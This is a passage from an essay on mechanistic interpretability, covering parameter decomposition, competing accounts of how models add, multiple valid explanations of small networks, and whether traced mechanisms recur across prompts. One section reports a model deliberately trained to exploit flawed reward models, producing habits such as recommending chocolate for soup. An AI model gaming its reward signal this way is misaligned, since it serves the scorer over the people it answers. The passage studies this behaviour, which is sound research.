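A short search for harmful combinations of supposedly unimportant pieces does limited damage, but a longer one finds combinations that ruin the model's predictions. Bushnaq and colleagues want a more robust decomposition, but they don't think complete robustness is the right goal. In a large network, every unused piece contributes a little noise, and an optimiser can select pieces whose noise adds up. Requiring that no such combination exist could rule out decompositions that are accurate for all practical purposes.

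They suggest asking instead which combinations people would use, and on which inputs. General claims would use unions of explanations from different prompts, which are far fewer than all possible combinations. One could test these unions directly by merging the explanations of a hundred prompts about brackets, then running the merged set on all hundred and on some new ones. Bushnaq and colleagues propose something similar for future training, in which the search would concentrate on pieces that are important on other prompts. They leave open whether the present decomposition is robust enough to build global explanations.

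Of all these methods, parameter decomposition comes closest to structural transparency for the original model. It identifies parts of the "code" and estimates when each one matters. Bushnaq and colleagues used this knowledge to change the emoticons the model predicts by editing a single part, which would be difficult without knowing what that part did. They have not yet reached functional transparency, because their attribution graphs are not computational graphs from which a person could calculate an output. They traced only small parts of these graphs by hand, for a few behaviours of a model far smaller than Claude 3.5 Haiku.

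## Whether there is one algorithm to find

Functional transparency is knowledge of a system's algorithm, so it presupposes that the system has one. If Claude 3.5 Haiku worked out every sum by one short procedure, the graph for 36 + 59 might show most of it. If the model instead had thousands of rules that each cover some sums, the graph would show only the rules that applied to 36 + 59. All the available evidence might also fit several algorithms equally well.

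### Arithmetic by many partial rules

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) concluded in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* that language models do arithmetic neither by a general procedure nor by remembering answers. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two sizes of Llama 3, all open models much weaker than current ones.

They first identified which components affect the answer by running a model on a prompt such as "226 − 68 =", replacing one component's output with its output on another prompt, such as "21 + 17 =", and measuring how the probabilities of the two answers changed. In Llama3-8B, a few attention heads copy the numbers and the operator to the position of the equals sign, and the MLPs in the second half of the model compute the answer there. About 200 neurons in each of these MLPs, or 1.5%, were enough to produce correct answers.

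Many of these neurons follow simple rules. One is active on subtractions whose result is between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of the numbers in that range. No neuron has to identify the answer by itself, because the scores add up. The first rule in this table is the real one, and the other two are invented:

| Rule that applies to 226 − 68 | 148 | 150 | 158 | 168 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result is between 150 and 180 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
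| Result is between 140 and 160 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Result ends in 8 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 |

Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics". Their automated procedure matched 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation to at least one type of rule. When they switched off all the neurons of one type, accuracy fell from 95% by an average of about 29 points on the prompts that the rule covers, and by less on other prompts. One would expect a partial drop if several other rules still favour the right answer.

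They also chose neurons by prompt, switching off those whose rules applied to that sum. In Pythia, removing 25 such neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every stage of training they examined, while removing randomly chosen heuristic neurons reduced accuracy much less. So a better method does not seem to have replaced the heuristics later in training.

Beckmann and Queloz (2025, *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*) think that language models often use quite different kinds of mechanisms in parallel, and that this is an important difference from human cognition. They would therefore ask which mechanisms a particular model uses for a particular task, rather than how sophisticated language models are in general.

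One of their examples is Othello-GPT, a small model trained on transcripts of the board game Othello. It keeps an internal record of whose disc is on each square. When researchers altered the record, the model made moves that were legal only on the altered board. Late in a game, however, the model seems to rely on this record less, and the researchers suspected that it switches to simpler heuristics. If they are right, the claim that Othello-GPT chooses its moves by tracking the board holds for most positions but not all, and a graph from the middle of a game would not show the exceptions.

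Another example is a one-layer network that learned addition modulo 113, where the answer is the remainder after dividing the sum by 113. It first memorised its training examples and then gradually developed a general method. For part of the training it used two algorithms at once, memorisation and the general method, and researchers could measure each one by switching off the other.

### When a list of rules counts as an algorithm

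A list of rules is an algorithm if it specifies which prompts each rule covers and how to combine the results, although Nikankin and colleagues contrast a bag of heuristics with a real algorithm. A computer can run a program that consists of a thousand "if" statements, for example. Creel's definition of functional transparency does not limit the number of rules.

Creel says that kludges impede functional transparency, partly because nobody can say what a kludge contributes beyond making a broken program work. The arithmetic rules seem better in this respect, because we can easily say what a rule for results ending in 8 contributes.

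A closer comparison may be Creel's example of genetic programming, in which a computer produces programs by repeatedly mutating and recombining the most successful ones. The final algorithm can be so "complex, long, and unintuitive" that people know only what class of algorithm it is. Someone who has learned only that a model does arithmetic with a bag of heuristics is in much the same position.

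Writing out the whole list would be better, but only if the list were shorter than a record of the model's answers. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) connect understanding with compression. On their view, a person understands some observations if she has a shorter description from which she could reproduce them or predict new ones. They add that compression is not sufficient, since a zip file is shorter than the original but no easier to understand. A table of all sums of two numbers below 100 has 10,000 entries. "The result ends in 8" covers a thousand of them in five words, so a list of such rules could be much shorter than the table.

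The list would also have to reproduce the model's mistakes, and the rules and the prompts they cover are not enough for that. Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 prompts that Llama3-8B answered correctly with 50 that it got wrong. On average, more heuristic neurons applied to the prompts it got wrong, not fewer as they had suspected, but those neurons gave slightly less total support to the right answer. Some neurons stay inactive on prompts that their rule covers, and some promote the right answer only weakly. To predict the errors, the list would need each rule's strength and exceptions, and with enough exceptions it would be no shorter than the table.

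GPT-J would be a good model for testing such a list. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found that it answered 80.5% of the 10,000 sums correctly, which leaves 1,950 mistakes. If someone could use the list to predict the wrong answers GPT-J gives to sums that weren't used to compile the list, it would be fair to say she knows the algorithm. Predicting only the right answers would prove little, because anyone who can add could do that.

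### Many explanations of one small network

Even if a network has a definite algorithm, the usual tests might be unable to identify it. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) investigated this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using networks small enough to search exhaustively. They trained their main example, a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each, to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

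There are many ways to compute XOR from simpler logical steps, and they tested two. The first method checks whether at least one input is 1 and whether at least one is 0, and requires both. The second checks for "only A is 1" and "only B is 1", and accepts either:

| A, B | At least one 1 | At least one 0 | Only A | Only B | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
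| 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both methods always give the same answer, but they take different steps. After its first step, the first method no longer distinguishes (0, 1) from (1, 0), while the second still does.

Méloux and colleagues searched for explanations in two ways. One started from the network, as researchers do when they look for a circuit and then interpret it. They tried every subset of neurons and connections and found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly by themselves. For each circuit, they listed every way of labelling the neurons with logical operations that fitted their activity. They found 45,543 labellings in total, an average of about 536 per circuit.

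Part of the reason is that a neuron's activity can be any number, while a logical operation gives only 0 or 1, so labelling a neuron with an operation requires a cut-off. The same activity can fit AND with one cut-off and OR with another, much as the earlier toy feature's threshold determined which of the two it computed.

The other way was to start from the two methods and look for groups of neurons that could carry out their steps. Méloux and colleagues tested each candidate with interchange interventions, the swaps of internal activity that Millière and Buckner recommend for checking a proposed algorithm. They counted a match only if every swap had exactly the effect expected under the method. They found 159 matches, including some for each method, so a perfect score on this demanding causal test does not show which method this network uses.

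They repeated the search on networks trained to compute other logical operations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations, among networks with at least one, rose from 38 to 910,000 when they started from circuits and from 8 to 3,700 when they started from algorithms. No network had exactly one labelling of its circuits, and fewer than 2% had exactly one match with an algorithm. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 working circuits.

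These counts exaggerate the doubt about algorithms, because Méloux and colleagues treat the same algorithm in two different places as two incompatible explanations. The 159 matches, for example, involve only two algorithms. Location matters for structural transparency, but a person can know the algorithm without knowing where it is. Some of the 85 circuits may also reflect real redundancy. Méloux and colleagues ran each circuit separately, which shows what it can do but not how much it contributes when the whole network runs. If several circuits contribute, the network has parallel mechanisms, and a correct description would include them all. But neither point explains why two different algorithms both passed the causal test.

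Méloux and colleagues accept that the problem might not arise in large language models, but they think someone would have to show why. One of their results slightly supports this possibility. When they trained a network on several logical operations at once, the number of explanations fell, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity. But the fall stopped being significant after four operations, and a language model has far more neurons as well as more tasks.

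A stricter test on the same XOR network could show how serious the problem is. Méloux and colleagues suggest requiring an explanation to account for all of a network's internal states and to justify whatever it leaves out. Ayonrinde and Jaburi want the steps of an explanation to match the network's activity at every layer, and they argue that the network's own internal explanation is unique. If a test like this ruled out one of the two XOR methods, the problem would come from using weaker tests. If both methods still passed, it would be hard to say what fact about the network could make one of them the right answer.

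### The Clock account of addition

Two studies of language models explain the same behaviour differently. Nikankin and colleagues found a bag of heuristics in GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B. Kantamneni and Tegmark studied the same two models, along with Llama3.1-8B, and found one procedure, which they call the Clock algorithm.

According to Kantamneni and Tegmark, the models represent a number a by its position on a line and on four circles:

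a, cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T), for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

They call this shape a helix. On the circle with T = 10, a number's last digit determines its position, like the hours on a ten-hour clock. The model adds two numbers by combining their rotations. For 36 + 59, 36 is 0.6 of a turn and 59 is 0.9. These add up to 1.5 turns, which ends halfway round, at 5. On the circle with T = 100, the rotations are 0.36 and 0.59 of a turn, which add up to 0.95, at 95.

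The last circle seems to give the whole answer, but neighbouring numbers are very close together on it. Beckmann and Queloz explain how the modular addition network deals with this problem by adding up scores from several circles. Suppose a model scores each candidate by the cosine of its angle from the hand:

| Candidate | T = 100 | T = 10 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 2.000 |
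| 94 | 0.998 | 0.809 | 1.807 |
| 85 | 0.809 | 1.000 | 1.809 |

On the first circle, 94 does almost as well as 95, and on the second, 85 does exactly as well, but only 95 does well on both.

To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran it on a sum, replaced its activity at the first number with the fitted helix for another number, and measured how much the score of the new answer rose. It rose by 7.21, compared with 8.34 when they inserted the model's real activity for that number and 3.09 when they inserted a polynomial fit. They also found that attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the two numbers' helices to the last token, MLPs 14 to 18 build the helix of the sum, and MLPs 19 to 27 turn it into an answer.

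To some extent, this is the bag of heuristics in finer detail. A neuron could follow a rule by reading a clock. Suppose its input is

cos(2π(a + b − 8)/10)

and it becomes active above 0.9. The input is 1 when the sum ends in 8 and at most 0.809 otherwise, so the neuron is active only on sums ending in 8. A researcher who plots when it is active will find a rule, and one who plots its input will find a wave. Kantamneni and Tegmark did find that the inputs of GPT-J's most important neurons rise and fall in regular waves. Nikankin and colleagues grant that heuristics can rely on such periodic features but consider them only part of the picture. Beckmann and Queloz cite both papers, together with the addition study that used attribution graphs, as evidence that models add by combining several periods.

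The two accounts do disagree about how the parts fit together. On the Clock account, the middle layers build one quantity, the helix of the sum, and later neurons read from it. Nikankin and colleagues describe an unordered collection of independent rules. Kantamneni and Tegmark cannot rule this out for the crucial step, because they don't know how the MLPs build the helix of the sum. They suspect that the model uses identities such as

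cos(a + b) = cos(a) cos(b) − sin(a) sin(b)

but they could not isolate this calculation. If someone found it in the weights, the Clock would be the algorithm, and the heuristics would be its way of reading out the answer. If the middle layers turned out to contain many neurons that each recognise particular combinations of numbers, the Clock would be a neat summary of what a bag of heuristics achieves.

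Researchers could also replace the helix of the sum with the helix of a different sum, then check each later heuristic neuron. Neurons that depend on a shared quantity should all switch to the new sum, while neurons that follow independent rules should keep responding to the original numbers.

The result might well be mixed. Kantamneni and Tegmark say the Clock could be one of several methods in the same model. The helix of the sum also has less influence in Llama3.1-8B than in the other two models.

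### Whether people could understand the algorithm

A model could have a single algorithm that no person can understand. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's Principle of Explanatory Optimism is the conjecture that this does not happen, at least for networks that have learned to generalise. In its strong version, people can understand everything important to such a network's behaviour, and in its weak version, they can understand most of it. The principle would fail if models relied heavily on "alien concepts", which no one can translate into human terms.

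Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that mechanistic interpretability cannot succeed unless the principle is true, but they offer no arguments that it is true. Their wider account suggests why it might be. A network that does well on new cases must have learned some regularity in its training data, and a regularity allows a shorter description, just as an equation and a starting position can replace a long record of a pendulum's swings. But this only makes it likely that a short description exists, and the zip file example shows that a short description can be useless to a reader.

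The modular addition network is probably the best example for the principle. It first memorised examples from the 12,769 possible sums modulo 113, then replaced them with a method people can follow, which works by rotating around circles. But the network had one layer and learned one task, and networks like it made this change only when training penalised large weights. Kantamneni and Tegmark note that some other small transformers learned a different method for modular addition, called the Pizza algorithm. Networks that generalise equally well therefore don't all learn the same procedure.

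A bag of heuristics is consistent with the principle, since each rule is easy to understand, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi allow that some models use faulty heuristics. A more relevant finding is that Nikankin and colleagues could not match 9% of the important neurons, nearly 300 for each operation, to any rule, and found no clearly identifiable patterns when they inspected such neurons by hand. If a model could still do arithmetic with these neurons switched off, that would support the weak principle for this task. It would count against the principle if the model's accuracy collapsed and nobody could work out what the neurons did. Nobody can test the principle in general yet, because Ayonrinde and Jaburi leave it to others to define which systems it covers and how to measure "most" of their behaviour.

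### Explanations that only have to work

Méloux and colleagues also consider the pragmatic answer that an explanation doesn't have to be the only correct one if it lets people predict and control the model. They cite a recent dispute in which Makelov and colleagues objected that some interventions can activate normally dormant pathways and so produce explanations that misrepresent the mechanism. Wu and colleagues replied, among other things, that the explanations from their method still supported prediction and manipulation.

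The XOR network fits this answer because both methods give the right output for every input, and each correctly predicts the effect of swapping activity in the neurons matched to it. An engineer could use either. Méloux and colleagues compare this to the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which use different terms but make the same experimental predictions.

Creel opposes treating opaque systems as mere instruments. The pragmatic view gives up the claim to know which algorithm the model follows, but it is less extreme than the view she criticises because it still requires correct predictions about changes inside the model. How much detail these predictions need depends on their purpose. Ayonrinde and Jaburi observe that someone who only wants to steer a model roughly can accept a less precise explanation than someone who has to guarantee that it is safe.

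The pragmatic answer is harder to apply to a language model, because nobody can try every prompt. Two accounts may agree on every prompt researchers have tried and still disagree on others. So before treating two accounts as equally good, researchers should look for a prompt or an intervention on which their predictions differ. Suppose a neuron in GPT-J is active whenever a sum is between 50 and 80. If it responds only to sums in that range, it should be inactive on 82 + 83. If it depends only on the sum's position on the circle with T = 100, it should be active, because 165 and 65 are at the same point on it.

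## Whether mechanisms recur from prompt to prompt

Researchers who find a mechanism on one prompt can look for it on others of the same kind. The result depends on what they count as the same mechanism. In the "during" test in *Circuit Tracing*, for example, no single feature was active on all twelve prompts.

### Counting features or groups of features

The Anthropic researchers, who wrote the prompts themselves, suggest that each feature they did find may represent a different kind of context in which "during" comes next. This table invents three such features:

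| Prompt about | "During" before a war | "During" before a season | "During" before a meeting | Supernode "say 'during'" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food rationing | active | inactive | inactive | active |
| Bird migration | inactive | active | inactive | active |
| A ringing phone | inactive | inactive | active | active |

The three prompts have no features in common, but if we group the three features into one supernode, the same step appears in every prompt. *Circuit Tracing* acknowledges that it is hard to study how well mechanisms generalise, since different members of a group may be active on different prompts.

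Counting features can therefore hide recurrence, which is why Lindsey and colleagues call the amount of generalisation they found "only a lower bound". Grouping features can also make a mechanism appear to recur when it doesn't. Nearly every graph that ends in "during" will contain features that promote the word, so a researcher who groups freely could find a "say 'during'" supernode on all twelve prompts, even if the earlier steps differed. Those earlier steps are more informative, because the model might predict "during" from the grammar of one sentence and from a memorised quotation in another.

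A single feature can play different roles on different prompts. In the graph for the prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas, one of the Texas features responds to law and government in Texas. Lindsey and colleagues think the legal part of its meaning hardly matters for the answer "Austin" but could matter a good deal on another prompt.

Swapping features between prompts, as Birardi and Paulo did with state capitals, is a better test because the result does not depend on how researchers label or group the features.

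### Rhyme planning in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Lindsey and colleagues studied one couplet in detail, in which "rabbit" rhymes with "grab it". The "rabbit" features at the line break also appear in the graph for an earlier word of the second line, "like", where they promote features for comparisons. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model reworded the line to lead up to "habit". So in this couplet, the planned word influenced the rest of the line as well as its ending.

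The researchers then took a random sample of 25 poems and injected either the "rabbit" features or a "green" feature from another poem. The model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. For example, it followed a line about moonlight with one that ended in "verdant green" instead of "peaceful night". One of the published "rabbit" lines ends in "hare" instead, which suggests that the features represent the idea of a rabbit as well as the word.

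This experiment shows that the model usually writes towards a planned word when someone else supplies it, but not how often the model chooses one itself. The best evidence on that is still that the researchers found planned words in only about half of the poems. So there is fairly good evidence of how Claude 3.5 Haiku uses a planned rhyme, but much less of how regularly it plans one.

### Antonyms in three languages

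Another case study used the prompt 'The opposite of "small" is "' in English, French and Chinese. Lindsey and colleagues found similar circuits for all three. Features for antonyms and for smallness led to features for largeness, while separate features tracked the language and helped select the right word.

The groups that the researchers had labelled multilingual contained 27 features. Of these, 20 (74%) were active on all three prompts, but only 10 (37%) had enough influence to survive pruning in all three graphs. The researchers had picked out these features partly for being active in many languages, so neither recurrence rate is an estimate for the graphs as a whole.

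Swapping features gave stronger evidence. The researchers suppressed the antonym features and activated synonym features from an English prompt, and the model gave a suitable synonym in each language. When they replaced the features for size with features for heat, also from an English prompt, it gave antonyms of "hot". They had to set the synonym features to an unnaturally strong six times their original activity, although the swap began to work at about four times in every language. The swaps are especially useful here because the graphs leave out a crucial step, in which the antonym features affect the answer by changing where attention heads attend.

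To look beyond three prompts, the researchers collected paragraphs on many topics and had Claude translate them into French and Chinese. They recorded which features were active anywhere in each text and calculated

overlap = features active in both texts / features active in either text

For example, if two texts each activate 300 features and have 100 in common, the overlap is 100/500, or 0.2. The baseline was the same comparison between unrelated paragraphs. Features in the first and last layers were highly specific to one language, while those in the middle layers were more often shared. Claude 3.5 Haiku shared more features between languages than a smaller model did, particularly between languages with different scripts. This is much broader evidence than three prompts about "small", but it concerns only features. Two translations could activate the same features even if the model connects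 those features differently in each.

### Addition features outside sums

The addition features that Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic first studied on "calc: 36+59=" also appear in other formats. When they asked for the same sum in ordinary conversation, the graph contained the same features for the inputs, the lookup step and the result.

The lookup table feature for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9 also activated on many text passages that contained no sums. One was a table of astronomical measurements in which a period began at minute 6. Earlier periods had lasted 38 or 39 minutes, so the model predicted that this one would end at minute 45. Another was a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal began in 1960, so adding 36 to 1959 gives the year of that volume, 1995.

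The graph for the citation contained five features from the arithmetic graphs and features for the journal's founding date. When the researchers replaced the lookup features for 6 plus 9 with those for 9 plus 9, the model's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998. This is strong evidence of reuse, because the replacement changed the citation in the way one would expect from studying sums.

However, the researchers found these passages by starting with the feature, not by sampling texts that call for adding 6 and 9 and counting how many activate the feature. The result shows that one component serves several tasks, but not how often the model adds 6 and 9 by another method.

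The component can also have a different role on another prompt. For example, the model completes the line of code "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==" with 27. In the graph, the features for 4 plus 5 promote the answer 9, as they would in a simple sum. But other features indicate that the expression has more steps, and together they lead to 27. A researcher who knew only the graph for 4 + 5 would correctly expect the lookup step but not what the model does with its result.

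### Refusals and trained biases

Lindsey and colleagues used a mechanism involving the "can't answer" features, which they had found on some prompts, to explain a mistake on another. They had identified "known answer" features, which suppress the "can't answer" ones, from the question about Michael Jordan's sport. When they asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to name a paper by Josh Batson, a member of their group, it replied that it could not, and none of the "known answer" features was active. Strongly activating those features made the model name a nonexistent book, "The Batson Principle".

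When asked about the better-known researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a paper he did not write. Several of the "known answer" features were weakly active, and suppressing them enough made the model decline to answer. So features found in questions about sport helped explain an error about academic papers. The mechanism did not pass every test, though. Activating the "unknown name" features was not enough to make the model refuse the question about Michael Jordan, and many interventions had to be very strong.

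A shared mechanism can also matter more on one prompt than on another. Lindsey and colleagues examined a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to please flawed reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. One group of features for these flaws was active in every conversation. Suppressing it had the following effects on three odd habits:

| Habit | Before | After |
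|---|---|---|
| Adding a rhyme about the poem it has just written | about 48% of responses | about 12% |
| Telling people to call the emergency number after a question about law schools | 42% | 6% |
| Recommending chocolate for soup | top answer "chocolate" | top answer "vegetables" |

In the graph for the soup question, most of the support for "chocolate" came through ordinary features for recipes and herbs, although the table suggests one explanation for all three. The mechanism behind the poem also contributed to the soup answer, but someone who generalised from the poem would miss the main cause.

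### The scope of the Haiku findings

Lindsey and colleagues describe their results as "only claims about specific examples", but in the introduction they write that Claude 3.5 Haiku "routinely" performs several reasoning steps internally and that its computations generalise across very different contexts. The tests on poems, languages and addition give these broader claims some support, but the published cases come from the roughly one quarter of prompts for which the graphs were informative.

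Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Haiku in October 2024 and has since replaced it with newer models. Lindsey and colleagues list how these mechanisms appear in other models as an open question. Most later work on that question uses open models even smaller than Claude 3.5 Haiku.

### Planning in open models

In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Michael Hanna and Emmanuel Ameisen tested planning in five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. (Ameisen was also a lead author of *Circuit Tracing*, so this was not a fully independent check.) They count a representation of a future word as a plan only if it causes the model both to output that word later (forward planning) and to write a context that suits the word (backward planning).

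Their simplest task was the choice between "a" and "an". After "Someone who handles financial records is", a model should output "an" if it is going to output "accountant" next. They wrote a set of such prompts and counted a feature as a planning feature if it was active on the last word of the prompt and met at least one of two conditions. Either the feature promotes the planned word or its beginning, or the planned word appears in at least five of the ten texts that activate the feature most. This rule lets different features count as the same kind of step on different prompts, without anyone grouping them by hand.

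The 14-billion-parameter model chose "an" correctly in more than 80% of the cases that called for it. Switching off the planning features made the models worse at choosing "an" but had almost no effect when the right word was "a", even though there were about as many planning features in both cases. "A" is much more common in English, so the models seem to choose it by default whether or not they have planned a noun. A researcher who only counted features would conclude that planning recurs on both kinds of prompt, but the interventions show that it affects the answer mainly when the right word is "an".

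Model size also mattered. The models with 4 and 8 billion parameters had far fewer planning features active when they failed to output a required "an" than when they output it correctly. Boosting these features to five times their usual activity corrected many of the errors, while boosting random features did not help. These models seem to have the mechanism but not to use it reliably.

To study rhymes, Hanna and Ameisen had a larger Qwen model write couplets on 43 topics and kept 985 first lines. Each of the five models then wrote its own second lines, and the researchers drew graphs for up to 100 successful rhymes per model. In the larger models they found a recurring circuit. When the second line is about to end, features that detect this make the model attend to the end of the first line, where it gets the rhyme sound. This is much closer to improvisation than what Claude 3.5 Haiku did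 with "rabbit".

Hanna and Ameisen also tested whether the rhyme could act as a plan. At the end of the first line, they suppressed the features for its rhyming sound and boosted those for a sound from another couplet. The larger models then produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, compared with about 60% accuracy for ordinary rhymes in the largest model. So the early features influence the ending, but the new lines suited the new rhyme no better than the original lines did, which counts against backward planning. In a small minority of couplets, the largest model had features for a specific word such as "night" just before a phrase like "in the night". They suspect that this is the start of a short-range planning mechanism.

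They conclude that the models do not use one circuit for all planning tasks. The successful cases share a pattern in which features for a planned word activate features that prepare for it, but a model can learn this pattern for articles without learning it for couplets.

Other studies of couplets disagree about the role of the line break, which was the crucial position in Claude 3.5 Haiku. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) counts a position as an active planning site only if it meets two conditions. A simple classifier must be able to read the coming rhyme from the model's activity there, and replacing that activity with activity from a run with a different rhyme must redirect the output towards that rhyme.

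*What's the plan?* (2026) compares a feature for words that rhyme with "night" in Gemma 2 9B with a similar feature in Llama 3.1 8B. Both are active on the rhyming words. The Gemma feature is also active at the line break after the first line, and steering the model there changes the rhyme. The Llama feature is not especially active at the line break, and steering there does not change the rhyme. The comparison covers only one feature in each model, but it suggests that similar features in different models can have the same apparent meaning and still play different roles in the mechanism.

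*Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) tried to reproduce the Claude result on open models with publicly available cross-layer transcoders. In all the rhyme pairs it tested, it found no plan at the line break and no effect on the rhyme from intervening there. Lindsey and colleagues traced back from a completed rhyme, but this paper searched for features whose decoder weights promote a rhyming word, so it could have missed a plan that the model stores in some other form.

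In the same study, steering had its greatest effect close to where the model outputs the rhyme. Steering in random directions also had its greatest effect there, though a much weaker one, so the position of the peak is not evidence of planning. The size of the effects differed by six orders of magnitude between transcoders, and the study attributes this to the transcoders, not the models. A researcher who compared models only by the strength of steering could therefore mistake a difference between transcoders for a difference between mechanisms.

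### Overlap between reworded prompts

Rewording a prompt without changing the task is a more direct test of whether a circuit depends on the prompt's exact wording. For each entity it tested, *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* used five phrasings that called for the same answer and drew a graph for each. It measured the overlap between sets of features as Lindsey and colleagues did for translations. In every subject area, the sets overlapped well above chance and individual features behaved consistently. Each feature's activity pattern had a stability score above 0.90, and the word on which the feature was most active matched in 85% to 98% of cases.

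The overlap was strongest in the early layers, which weakens the result somewhat. Early features often respond to particular words, and different questions about the same entity are likely to contain its name. High overlap in the middle layers too, or successful swaps between the phrasings, would be stronger evidence that the method of answering recurs.

*Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) provides a better scale for judging overlap. It studied models that rate texts and chose the three structured tasks with the most pairs of minimally different prompts. They concern whether a sentence is grammatical, how similar two sentences are, and whether one follows from another. The study traced a circuit for each task in Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B, reworded the instructions and traced it again. For the last task in the Qwen model, it compared the 200 strongest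 connections:

| Circuits compared | Shared connections |
|---|---|
| Original and reworded instructions | 74.9% |
| Two halves of the same task's data | 65–70% |
| Different but related tasks | 24–49% across the tasks studied |
| Random connections | below 5% |

Rewording the instructions changed the circuit about as little as using a different sample of data did. Even in tests that also renamed the prompt's labelled fields, in every comparison more than 45% of the components were the same. This is some of the clearest evidence that a circuit can survive a change of wording. But each circuit describes a whole set of prompts, so a connection could appear in both versions without being important on every prompt in the set. Circuits for different tasks also overlap well above chance, so a shared connection may be used for rating texts in general and reveal little about how the model recognises,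 say, a grammatical sentence.

*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) used graphs to trace what produced the output of a probe, a simple classifier that detects a concept such as toxicity from a model's activity. It compared graphs for 100 prompts per concept. The features that best predicted the probe's output appeared 6 to 21 times as often as a random feature, most consistently for toxicity and sentiment and less so for reasoning. The rest of each graph varied a good deal between prompts.

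In the study's interpretation, the graphs share a core of features and differ in the features around it. That seems plausible, but a ratio can make the core look more constant than it is. If a random feature appeared in 2 of the 100 graphs, one that was 6 to 21 times as common would appear in 12 to 42, still fewer than half. The core features were also chosen because they predicted the reading, so one would expect them to recur more than most.

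### Which kinds of behaviour recur

The best evidence that mechanisms recur is for components that perform the same operation on different inputs, such as adding two final digits or finding an opposite. When researchers moved these components between prompts, the model gave the answers they expected. A complete graph recurs much less exactly, because the features that supply the inputs and the steps that use the result change with the prompt.

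A mechanism recurs less consistently where the model has another way to succeed. The model can finish a couplet by planning a word in advance or by finding a rhyme only when it reaches the last word, and it can output "a" without first working out which noun will follow. Hanna and Ameisen think that models learn to plan only where planning reduces their prediction errors enough to justify the capacity it uses. If so, a model may use different mechanisms on two prompts that look alike to a person, because an easier method works on one of them.

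Researchers can detect recurrence only where their tools have suitable features. *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (2026) searched small models' transcoders and found distinct features for groups of rhymes, but none for types of code or kinds of cooking. It suggests that rhymes are common enough in web poetry and nursery rhymes for the models to develop specialised representations of their sounds. The models might still plan code or recipes in a form that transcoder features do not capture. This may be partly why researchers often study rhyming, since it is unusually easy to detect with these tools.

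Most of the evidence on whether mechanisms recur comes from short prompts with a single important word in the answer. Lindsey and colleagues had not scaled their method beyond prompts of about a hundred tokens, and their graphs give little insight when a response depends on reasoning spread over several sentences. There is therefore little basis for predicting whether the mechanisms behind longer reasoning recur as consistently.

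## What justifies moving from single cases to a general claim

Researchers can trace only some of the prompts that a general claim covers. To draw conclusions about the rest, they need evidence for a further premise, such as that the untraced prompts resemble the traced ones. How much evidence they need depends on what they want to conclude.

### Five claims, from one answer to many models

Claude 3.5 Haiku completed "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", and the main path in the attribution graph for this answer goes through Texas. Someone who has seen the graph might draw any of these conclusions:

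| Claim | Premise it adds | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| On this prompt, the model reached "Austin" through Texas | The graph matches what the original model did | Interventions in the original model |
| The model contains a mechanism that goes from a city to its state and then to the state's capital | The steps came from reusable parts, not from a peculiarity of the prompt or the tools | The same parts doing the same job on at least one other input |
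| The model uses this mechanism for questions about US cities | The untraced questions resemble the traced ones | A random sample, or tests of what can change without disturbing the mechanism |
| This is the algorithm by which the model names capitals | No other route does much of the work | Correct predictions of the model's mistakes, and of its answers when researchers switch the mechanism off |
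| Other language models use it too | Whatever produced the mechanism in this model is also present in the others | The same tests on a sample of models |

Anthropic warns that a graph captures only a fraction of the computation, even on short prompts, so an accurate claim about a single case is usually that the model reached its answer partly through the mechanism the graph shows.

The claim that a mechanism exists is informative when the parts behind the model's steps can do the same job with a different input. It would be trivial if it meant only that the model went through some steps.

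Calling a mechanism the algorithm for a capability is a much stronger claim than saying the model always uses it, because a mechanism could be active on every question about capitals and still contribute little to the answers. Lindsey and colleagues found several paths to the answer on almost every prompt they studied. In the question about Michael Jordan's sport, for example, one path to "basketball" depended on features for Jordan, while another came from the word "sport" and promoted sports in general.

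A model's mistakes can help show which route matters. Williams and colleagues recommend looking for behavioural "signatures" of particular algorithms, such as how performance breaks down in unusual cases. Suppose a model wrongly places Kansas City, Missouri, in Kansas. If it answers in two steps, it should name Topeka, the capital of Kansas. If it has memorised a capital for each city separately, its mistake about the state need not affect the answer. Earlier studies that Lindsey and colleagues cite suggest another signature. On some two-step questions, the model completes the first step so late that the remaining layers cannot perform the second, even though earlier layers contain the necessary knowledge.

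Even if an account predicts the model's mistakes, other accounts might predict them equally well, as happened with the small XOR network. Williams and colleagues also doubt that a network has one correct level of description. A researcher can avoid both problems by claiming only that an account accurately describes the model's method at a stated level of detail.

### Shared weights

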